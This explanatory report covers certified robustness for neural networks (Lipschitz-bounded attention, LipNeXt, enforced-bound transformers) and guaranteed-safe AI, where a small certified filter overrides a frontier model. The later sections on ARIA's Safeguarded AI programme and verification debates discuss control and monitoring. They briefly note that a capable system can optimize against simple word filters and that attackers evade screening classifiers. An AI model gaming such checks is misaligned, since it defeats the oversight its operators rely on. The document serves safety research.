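To bound attention for all inputs, Kim and colleagues replaced the inner product in the score with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the three-token example, the scores for the query x become 0, −(x − R)² and −(x + R)². Distant tokens now receive almost no weight, and the slope of the first token's output at x = 0 never exceeds about 1.65, whatever R is.

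This works only if the query and key matrices are the same. The general bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length. For one head of width 64 with weight matrices of norm 1, the bound at 1,000 tokens is about 74. That is far below 10,500, but multiplying the bounds for 12 such layers would still give more than 10²².

*LipsFormer* (2023) changes the rest of the transformer as well. Brau and colleagues explain that it replaces the inner product with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not their lengths. It also replaces layer normalization, which can greatly magnify small differences when a token's entries are nearly equal. Finally, it scales down what each layer adds to the residual connection. The resulting image classifiers trained without the usual warm-up period of low learning rates.

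Sinkhorn attention removes the dependence on text length in another way. It rescales the weights so that the total weight each token receives is also 1, which prevents all n outputs from copying the same token. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) proves a bound for such heads that does not depend on the number of tokens. But the bound includes the factor 1 + 2Be^(4B), where the constant B depends on the heads. This factor is about 110 for B = 1 and 12,000 for B = 2.

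Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed an attention layer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query at any text length. It replaces a token x by

x − η Σ aⱼAyⱼ

where the yⱼ are the tokens in the text, the aⱼ are their attention weights and A is a trained matrix. For single numbers, the slope with respect to x is 1 minus η times the weighted variance of the Ayⱼ. Variance is also what makes ordinary attention unbounded, but here the layer subtracts it, much as the function x − 2relu(x) subtracts a correction from its input. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible value of (Ay)², the slope stays between −1 and 1.

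This guarantee applies only when x moves and the tokens yⱼ stay fixed. In self-attention, each token is both an x and one of the yⱼ, so the yⱼ move too. For example, suppose A = −1, η = 2 and all tokens lie between −1 and 1. If every token equals t, the layer turns each into t + 2t = 3t, so it triples any change made equally to all of them. Furuya and colleagues prove that the sensitivity to the yⱼ is finite, but do not limit it to 1. They also note that the permitted η depends on the range of the tokens entering each layer, which is generally difficult to estimate.

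Their main theorem is that, on a bounded set of inputs, these transformers can approximate any function with a single output that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a given Lipschitz bound in the other tokens. The proof does not cover functions with several outputs, such as language models, which have one output for every possible next token.

Furuya and colleagues also describe an anonymous 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*. It uses proximal maps, which define the layer's output as the solution of a minimization problem. According to its title, the Lipschitz bound is 1 for all inputs and text lengths, which is the property that a chain of layers needs.

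Researchers have had more success certifying image classifiers that don't use attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids attention because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider bounded attention more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

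### From one head to a full stack

Certifying an existing transformer requires turning bounds on individual heads into a set that contains every vector the next layer could receive. The residual connection adds the heads' outputs, so for any one direction we can add the bounds of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer. But the sum may be loose, because different heads may reach their worst cases at different inputs. A certificate also loses information if it lets the next layer's tokens vary independently, because they all depend on the same original perturbation.

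Ataei measured a related loss of tightness within GPT-2's layers by subtracting the best linear approximation from a layer's output and bounding what remained. Bound propagation bounds each operation separately and adds the bounds, even though there may be no single input at which the operations reach all of them. For example, normalization might subtract the mean from a 768-entry vector and compute the squared length of the result. If the original vector has length at most ρ, that squared length is at most ρ², but bounding each entry separately gives 767ρ².

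Across 132 tests, the theory predicted that this effect alone would make bounds on the remainder a median of 140 times too large. CROWN's bounds at the smaller radii were 1.3 to 2.3 times larger than predicted. When perturbations are small enough, the linear approximation accounts for most of the change, but errors in the remainder carry over into later layers. A full certificate would need a relaxation that couples all the operations in a layer, as Ataei's does within a head.

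The perturbation must also stay small throughout the model. If each GPT-2 layer made it 50% larger relative to the length of the vectors, it would be about 86 times larger when it reached the last layer. To stay below 0.4% there, it would have to start below 0.005%. Ataei suggests controlling the sensitivity during training. The constant that determines a head's certified accuracy has an explicit formula and is differentiable almost everywhere in the weights, so training could include a penalty on it.

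Bounded attention would simplify a proof for the full stack, but every part would need a bound that holds when all the tokens change at the same time. The attention layer would need a joint bound close to 1 at any text length, and the residual connections, the normalization and any expert router would need compatible bounds. These bounds would remove the need to solve a semidefinite program for the full stack. A developer would still have to train a language model with these layers and show that its predictions have large enough margins for the certificate to cover meaningful changes to the input.

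## What built-in guarantees cost in capability

Building a Lipschitz bound into a network lowers its accuracy, and how much depends heavily on the task. The largest image classifiers with a bound of 1 correctly label up to 57% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs exceed 80%. The loss was proportionally larger in language. A small model held to a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. The developers had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match the unconstrained model.

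### Image classifiers with up to two billion parameters

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) describes the training of 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. Nearly all the parameters are in orthogonal matrices, two for each of 32 blocks. Earlier designs compute such matrices from free parameters on every training pass, for example with the Cayley transform. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and updates them only by rotating them.

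The optimizer converts each gradient step into a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and multiplies the weights by e^A, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, the matrix A with rows (0, −0.03) and (0.03, 0) gives a rotation by 0.03 radians. Adding the step directly would multiply the weights by I + A, which stretches every vector by 0.045%, and a thousand such steps would stretch vectors by 57%. Computing e^A exactly is slow for large matrices, so LipNeXt uses I + A + ½A² for small steps and more terms for larger ones. With I + A + ½A², a thousand steps in the example stretch vectors by only 0.01%. After each pass through the training data, the program removes the accumulated error by resetting every singular value to 1.

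The network also has to move information between parts of the image. Convolutions usually do this, but they can lose information. For example, a filter that averages neighboring pixels turns a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 into zeros. Hu and colleagues state that a filter applied to one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This claim needs a limit on filter size, which the paper omits. It holds for filters up to about half the image's width, which includes the small ones in common use, but on a row of four pixels whose ends are joined, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves distances.

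A filter with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere shifts the image. Each LipNeXt block therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the other channels in place. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels, so successive blocks move different combinations of them. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so it doesn't increase distances either.

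The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier 1-Lipschitz or Lipschitz-regularized designs on ImageNet. A radius of 1 equals changing one color value of one pixel over its full range. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color image, the same size of change alters each value by less than one step.

| Model | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
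| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by 8 percentage points at radius 1. At the smaller radius, it gained 3.6 points over the best earlier model trained on the same data, but only half a point over BRONet, which was trained with generated images and has 1/23 as many parameters.

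Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius. Both two-billion-parameter models have the same Lipschitz bound of 1, but the one trained for radius 1 is 16 points less accurate on clean images because it was trained to produce margins seven times as large.

Networks with built-in guarantees are still much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. AlexNet reached about 59% on ImageNet in 2012, slightly more than the best LipNeXt model. The strongest unconstrained classifiers have exceeded 90% since 2021, though they trained on far more images and have no guarantee. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin was 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 erased it. The 1-Lipschitz network's prediction was certified not to change under any perturbation shorter than 0.24.

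Larger models may narrow the gap. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the parameter count from 64 million to 1 billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points per doubling. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the count from one to two billion added 1.3 points. If each further doubling added a similar amount, a model with the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reach a certified accuracy of 35 to 40%.

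That extrapolation covers almost ten doublings, and data could run out first. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%. But certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3% because the larger model overfitted. Adding generated images to the training set raised certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training data added about 5% to certified robust accuracy, so data may matter more than parameters.

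LipNeXt's guarantee also depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, which runs in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. If rounding let each of the 64 matrices stretch vectors by 0.2%, the network's Lipschitz bound would be about 1.14 and every certified radius would shrink by 12%. A developer could correct for this by measuring the singular values of the finished weights.

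### Language transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Their baseline was well tuned because it came from a public benchmark whose participants compete to train such a model on web text as fast as possible.

They first changed every part that had no usable bound. To keep each residual connection from doubling the bound, they replaced the sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average, giving the output a weight of 1/24 because the model has 24 such connections. They also removed the normalization layers, divided the activation function by its steepest slope, and divided the attention scores by the width of the head instead of its square root.

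After every training step, the norm of each weight matrix was limited to a chosen cap. The optimizer was Muon, whose updates have a known spectral norm, so one can calculate how much each step must shrink the weights to stay under the cap. Of the three methods for limiting the norm, spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix, while the other two mainly reduce the singular values that are too large. The table shows the results.

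| Cap on weight norms | Method | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spectral normalization | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | hard cap | 0.7 billion | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8 | soft cap | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8 | spectral normalization | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | spectral normalization | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
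| none | unmodified baseline | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Measured by loss, the model with a bound of 10 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely options, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model with a cap of 16 matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text.

Tight bounds reduced performance much less on smaller tasks. A two-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not be well tuned. They also trained two small image classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though one had a bound of 15.2 and the other had a bound about 500 times larger, at 7,618.8.

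Limiting the weights also helped training, which is a reason to do it even if nobody uses the certificate. Without normalization layers, the modified transformer diverged unless its weights were capped. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (November 2026) uses Lipschitz bounds mainly to improve training. It derives limits for the products in SwiGLU units, which DeepSeek-V4 also uses. A limit on each row of the weight matrices controls the size of the individual factors, and a limit on the spectral norm controls how much all of them can change together. An optimizer based on these limits trained a small language model faster than Muon with the same compute per step.

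### How the bound reaches 10²⁶⁴

Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound in two passes through the model. The first bounds how large the token vectors can become at each layer, and the second bounds how much each layer can amplify a change. They measure a vector's size by its root mean square (RMS), which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries, and use the largest value over all tokens.

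If the bound before a block is L and the block's own bound is B, the weighted average gives

L_new = (23/24)L + (1/24)BL

With a bound of 1 for every block, L never grows. The final bound of 10 in the most constrained model therefore comes mostly from the last step, which multiplies the scores by 8.

Suppose every weight matrix has the maximum norm σ. A feedforward block contains two matrices, so B = σ²/1.1289, where 1.1289 is the steepest slope of the original activation function. For σ = 16, B is about 227, and the block multiplies L by about 10.4.

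For attention, B also depends on the token vectors. When a query or key changes, the attention weights shift from some values to others, and the effect on the output is proportional to the size of the values and of the keys or queries. If a is the maximum RMS of the token vectors, then B = σ⁴a². At the first layer a is 1, so B is 65,536. But each pair of attention and feedforward blocks can make the vectors about 47 times longer. By the twelfth attention block, their RMS can reach 2 × 10¹⁸ in this calculation, so a² multiplies B by more than 10³⁶ for that block alone.

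Multiplying everything gives about 10²⁷⁴ for a cap of 16 and 10¹³⁷ for a cap of 8. The exponents of these estimates are close to those reported for spectral normalization, 10²⁶⁴ and 10¹³⁴. The exponent grows roughly with the square of the depth, because every layer lengthens the vectors that all later attention blocks receive. A model with 61 layers, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would have a bound of about 10²⁷⁰⁰ with the same cap and the averaging weight adjusted for depth.

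### From bounds to certified radii

If the Lipschitz bound L is measured in Euclidean distance, a prediction's certified radius is its margin (the gap between the two highest scores) divided by √2 · L. For LipNeXt, L is 1, so a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41, and a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.20.

If a language model assigns its top token ten times the probability of its second, the margin between their scores is ln 10, or about 2.3. The transformer's bound, L = 10, uses RMS for the output as well as the input, and the output has one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Converting the output to Euclidean length multiplies the bound by √50,257, or about 224. The certified radius is then 0.0007, or 0.07% of the length of a token's vector, though all tokens may move by that much at once. Without the conversion, the formula would give 0.16, which looks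 similar to LipNeXt's smaller radius but isn't comparable.

Part of this loss is avoidable. The general formula assumes the worst pair of scores, but a certificate for two particular tokens could use the weights that produce their scores. For two tokens with typical weights and 768-entry vectors, the width of GPT-2 small, the radius would be about eight times larger, or 0.6%.

With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the same margin gives a radius of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁷. No number format used for AI models can represent such a small change to an ordinary token vector, so the certificate proves only that the prediction stays the same when the input does.

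### How much of the bound is slack

Newhouse and colleagues reply that their bound is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160, so the model operates far from the worst case the calculation allows. They point to the work of Fazlyab and colleagues as a way to tighten the bound, but leave this to future research.

The small activations don't close much of the gap. If someone proved that no token vector had an RMS above 160, the estimate of 10²⁷⁴ would fall to about 10¹⁰⁶. If a normalization layer held every vector to an RMS of 1, the weight norms alone would still give about 10⁵³. The activations were also measured only on a sample of text, which isn't enough for a certificate because it has to cover every input.

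LipSDP would also help less than it might seem, because it applies to the feedforward blocks, which directly contribute a factor of only about 10¹². Most of the bound comes from attention. A tighter certificate there would need something like Ataei's semidefinite relaxation, extended from single heads to whole layers. To bring the bound from 10²⁶⁴ down to 10, such methods would have to tighten each of the 24 blocks by a factor of about 10¹¹ on average. The model's true sensitivity could be low enough to allow this, but nobody has measured it.

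### Why language pays more

A small bound prevents an attention head from picking out one earlier word in a long text. The proof that an attention block is 1-Lipschitz requires queries and keys with an RMS of at most 1, which keeps every attention score between −1 and 1. The softmax can then give one token at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, no token can receive more than about 0.7% of the total weight. With a cap of 16, scores in the first layer can reach 256, which is enough to put nearly all the weight on a single token. LipNeXt avoids this problem because its shifts move information between fixed positions, but a language model has to find the relevant word wherever it occurs.

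*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for strings of zeros and ones. It considers transformers whose normalization layers include a small positive constant to prevent division by zero, as is usual in practice. With fixed weights, such a transformer can't compute a yes-or-no function with a fixed margin on strings of every length unless the answer is always the same. Its attention scores are bounded, so the attention weight on any one symbol shrinks in inverse proportion to the string's length. In a long enough string, flipping one symbol therefore changes the output by less than the margin, which isn't enough to change the answer. Flipping more symbols one at a time can't change it either.

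The theorem is about texts of unlimited length, so it doesn't prevent a given model from responding to one word in a text of ordinary length. It does suggest that a model needs larger weights to stay responsive to single words as texts get longer, and larger weights raise the kind of bound that Newhouse and colleagues calculate.

These results don't prove that accurate language models need a high Lipschitz constant. A bound of 10 still lets a prediction change completely when one word changes, because replacing a word moves its vector a long way. The vectors of two unrelated tokens, each with an RMS of 1, are about 1.41 apart in RMS, so under a bound of 10 the difference between two scores could change by up to 4,500. The 10-Lipschitz model's low accuracy may therefore come from the strict limits on its weights rather than from the bound those limits were meant to guarantee.

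Theoretical results suggest the same, but only for functions with a single output, which excludes next-token prediction. Furuya and colleagues' approximation theorem is one such result, and Brau and colleagues cite a similar one for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. Neither result shows how large the network must be or whether training would find the right weights.

Language models are also harder to certify because users change whole tokens, whose vectors can be far apart. For an image classifier, a small perturbation should almost never change the label, so accuracy and a large radius are compatible in principle. For a language model with a bound of 10, the general formula requires a margin of about 4,500 to certify a prediction against replacing one token with an unrelated one, although a margin of 2.3 already makes one token ten times as likely as another. A certificate that strong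 would often be undesirable too, because adding "not" to a question should change the answer. Replacing a word with a synonym usually should not, but the distance between token vectors doesn't reliably separate the two cases.

Brau and colleagues describe one alternative, which counts the edits to a text and certifies that no set of edits up to a given size can change the label. This suits tasks such as detecting spam, where a few edits should rarely matter. For open-ended questions, a developer would first have to specify which edits should leave the answer unchanged.

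## Whether the certificate has to cover the whole frontier model

Even a tight Lipschitz bound for an entire frontier model would not prove that any of its outputs is correct or harmless. An alternative is to leave the large model uncertified and certify a small controller that can override it. This requires a mathematical model of the system under control and a written rule for what counts as safe. Engineers can supply both for many machines, but nobody has supplied them for conversation or open-ended research.

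### Stable and wrong

Suppose a robot measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle in meters and drives on when the score d − 5 is positive. The score has a Lipschitz bound of 1. At d = 1 the score is −4, so no measurement error below 4 meters can make the robot drive on. Now suppose a network trained on mislabeled data learned the score 5 − d instead. The bound is still 1, but at d = 1 the score is +4. The robot drives toward the obstacle, and the certificate guarantees that no measurement error below 4 meters will stop it.

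Swapping two labels in any classifier leaves every margin and every certified radius unchanged, so a certified radius does not show that the classifier's answer is correct. Brau and colleagues say that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the model is running, and that no current method is close to doing this.

Stability proofs for feedback loops have the same limitation. If a cruise controller updates a car's speed by xₖ₊₁ = ½xₖ + 25, the car settles at 50 km/h. With 60 in place of 25, it settles at 120 km/h. Both loops halve the gap between any two runs at every step, so the same certificate covers them.

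A sensitivity bound can help prove correctness near inputs whose right answers are known. Suppose a network's error is at most 0.1 at every test input, and both the network and the true function have a Lipschitz bound of 1. Then the error is at most 0.5 at any input within 0.2 of a test input. If the input is a single variable, tests spaced 0.4 apart extend this guarantee to the whole range. But a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and testing every combination of just two settings per value would take about 10⁹²⁵ images.

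### How a filter overrides a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety usually depends on an output's effects in the world, which a proof about inputs and outputs alone cannot cover. Its framework has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check its outputs.

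For a physical system, the world model is a model of the plant. Let x be the difference in degrees between a chemical tank's temperature and its target, and let u be the heating or cooling applied:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + qₖ

Without control, the difference grows by a fifth at each step. The term q stands for everything the engineers did not model, and they assume it is never larger than a tenth of x. The specification is that x stays between −10 and 10.

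A frontier model proposes u at each step. Before applying it, the filter computes the worst case for the next step, |1.2x + u| + 0.1|x|. The filter accepts the proposal if this is at most 10 and otherwise applies the backup action u = −x. At x = 8, a proposal of −1 gives a worst case of 9.4 and passes. A proposal of +2 gives 12.4, so the filter cools by 8, and the next difference is between 0.8 and 2.4. A less intrusive filter would choose the acceptable action nearest to the proposal, which here is −0.4.

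The proof for the backup action is a small semidefinite certificate. With u = −x, the next difference is 0.2x + q. Adding the quadratic constraint on q with a multiplier of 2 gives

(0.2x + q)² − x² + 2(0.01x² − q²) = −(q − 0.2x)² − 0.9x²

The right side is never positive, so the squared difference shrinks by at least a factor of ten at every step. The matrix has two rows whether the proposals come from a simple formula or from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

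The proof also assumes that the thermometer is accurate and that the cooling system is strong enough. If u can only range from −1 to 1, the worst case after full cooling from any x above 1 is 1.3x − 1, which exceeds x once x is above about 3.3. From x = 4, the temperature could keep rising under any controller, so the filter would have to intervene well before the limit of 10. The larger the region the engineers can certify, the more freedom the frontier model has.

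Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a runtime monitor that checks whether the plant still behaves as the world model predicts. When it doesn't, a backup controller should take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. The backup can have a more limited specification that rests on weaker assumptions.

They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then checking it again. If the world model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, this lower bound is 96% for an hour and 42% for a day.

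### Realistic sizes for a certified controller

A filter can use a small neural network as its backup controller. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained such controllers together with a storage function, which works like a measure of the system's energy. During training, a gradient-based attack searched for states that broke the safety conditions, and training corrected these violations. The finished certificate proves that the system never leaves a stated region and limits how strongly it amplifies disturbances.

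Junnarkar and colleagues used quadratic constraints only for the unmodeled part. For the known equations and the network, they used α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier that divides the region into smaller boxes. In two simulated examples, their method certified regions up to 78 times larger than an LMI that replaced every nonlinearity with quadratic constraints. The LMI also required a quadratic storage function, while the new method could train a more flexible one, so loose constraints may not explain the whole difference.

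Dividing a region into boxes becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) trained networks to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.3. Each network needed a proof that it never misclassifies a point on the inner sphere. The table compares how long two methods took to verify the trained networks.

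| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Semidefinite program | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 | 48 | 3 seconds | 106 seconds |
| 10 | 60 | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 hours |
| 40 | 240 | 163 seconds | not reported |

The comparison favors the semidefinite program because training used that program's bound. Even so, it suggests that semidefinite certificates are most useful for small networks that must be safe over a large region with many variables. The largest network had 20,000 parameters and was 91.8% accurate overall.

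Soletskyi and Dalrymple could not impose the same guarantee on the outer sphere because it would have applied to the inner sphere too. A semidefinite bound for a region also covers every point between any two points in that region. For the same reason, an engineer whose safe region has an obstacle in the middle would have to divide the region into convex pieces.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple mention that the largest system in one earlier work on provably safe control was a quadrotor with six state variables. The network in the spacecraft docking loop had 512 units. Certificates for systems of this size are already practical. A filter only has to recognize unsafe actions and have a safe one ready, so it doesn't need to match the frontier model's abilities.

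### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this approach in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at first. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the original aims were to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that enforce such guarantees. Nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

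The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its plan to fund a specialized machine-learning team because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, but existing projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

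ARIA says that AI advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA does not cite any technical failure of certified controllers. Both reasons point to a limit that better mathematics cannot remove, because a filter has no effect on a model that someone runs without it.

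Software is also an easier place to start, because a program's code already describes exactly what it does. Ammann cites an earlier US programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. But proofs about code mostly use logic, so the new projects may reveal little about semidefinite certificates. Ammann still lists physical systems as a later goal, where one certificate would cover a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. The current programme is due to end in 2027.

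### The plant model and the specification

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes certificates as arguments that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. If the world model is wrong or the specification leaves something out, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. In the tank example, the specification limits only the temperature, so the filter would let the frontier model keep swinging it between 9 degrees above the target and about 9 below from one step to the next, even if this cracked the tank.

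In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects to verification as a main strategy for AI safety. He argues that models with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. A filter avoids the size problem. Rounding still affects the filter, but engineers can treat rounding in a small controller as one more bounded disturbance.

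His objection to world models is harder to answer. He says of the three-part framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly on identifying threats, though he supports verification as part of a wider portfolio.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include uncertainty. For example, it could allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 2 meters per second. The guarantee would then cover every such movement, but a car that had to allow for all of them might barely move along a crowded street.

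They also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that could work. For example, someone may know that a particular toxin is deadly without being able to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

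Gödel's completeness theorem, which some defenders cite, implies that any property true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof from those axioms. But the axioms here include the world model, so the theorem cannot show that the world model is right. It also doesn't guarantee that the proof is short enough to find.

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows that the difficulty of proving safety depends heavily on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that synthesis machines should have to verify that their DNA is safe for humans. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues include a narrower goal among their easier ones: a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that checks orders against a list needs no model of the human body, but it might miss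 a newly designed virus.

Harmless advice from a chatbot is harder to specify than either. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the model itself "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a black box. Simpler substitutes, such as a list of forbidden words, can fail once a capable system optimizes against them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is a fair defense of their framework against those approaches, but the specification is still missing.

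### Uses for which size matters

The frontier model's size matters little when something smaller can check each of its actions or answers. This is true of the tank, and also of mathematics and some programming, where a model can submit a proof with its work. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. People still have to check that the statement being proved is the one they wanted.

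In some cases, developers can replace the network with verified code. Tegmark describes a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the same algorithm. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This may be much harder for more complex skills. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, which suggests that checking a large model's actions will often be easier than rewriting the model as code.

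For conversation and open-ended research, the missing specification is a bigger obstacle than size.

Network size matters more when a filter relies on a network for its measurements. A thermometer can measure the state of a tank, but a self-driving car may need a large vision network to locate pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can specify safety for the whole car without defining correct object detection. But the proof still needs a limit on the vision network's errors. A sensitivity certificate could show that a small amount of noise won't make the network miss a pedestrian it has already detected, but it couldn't show that the network detects every pedestrian.

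Classifiers that screen for dangerous requests to a chatbot are another case. As with spam, attackers look for small edits that change the classifier's decision, and there may be no plant model to catch a mistake. Such a classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects. Certifying an entire frontier model would be most valuable if developers used the model itself for perception or screening, with no independent check on its decisions.
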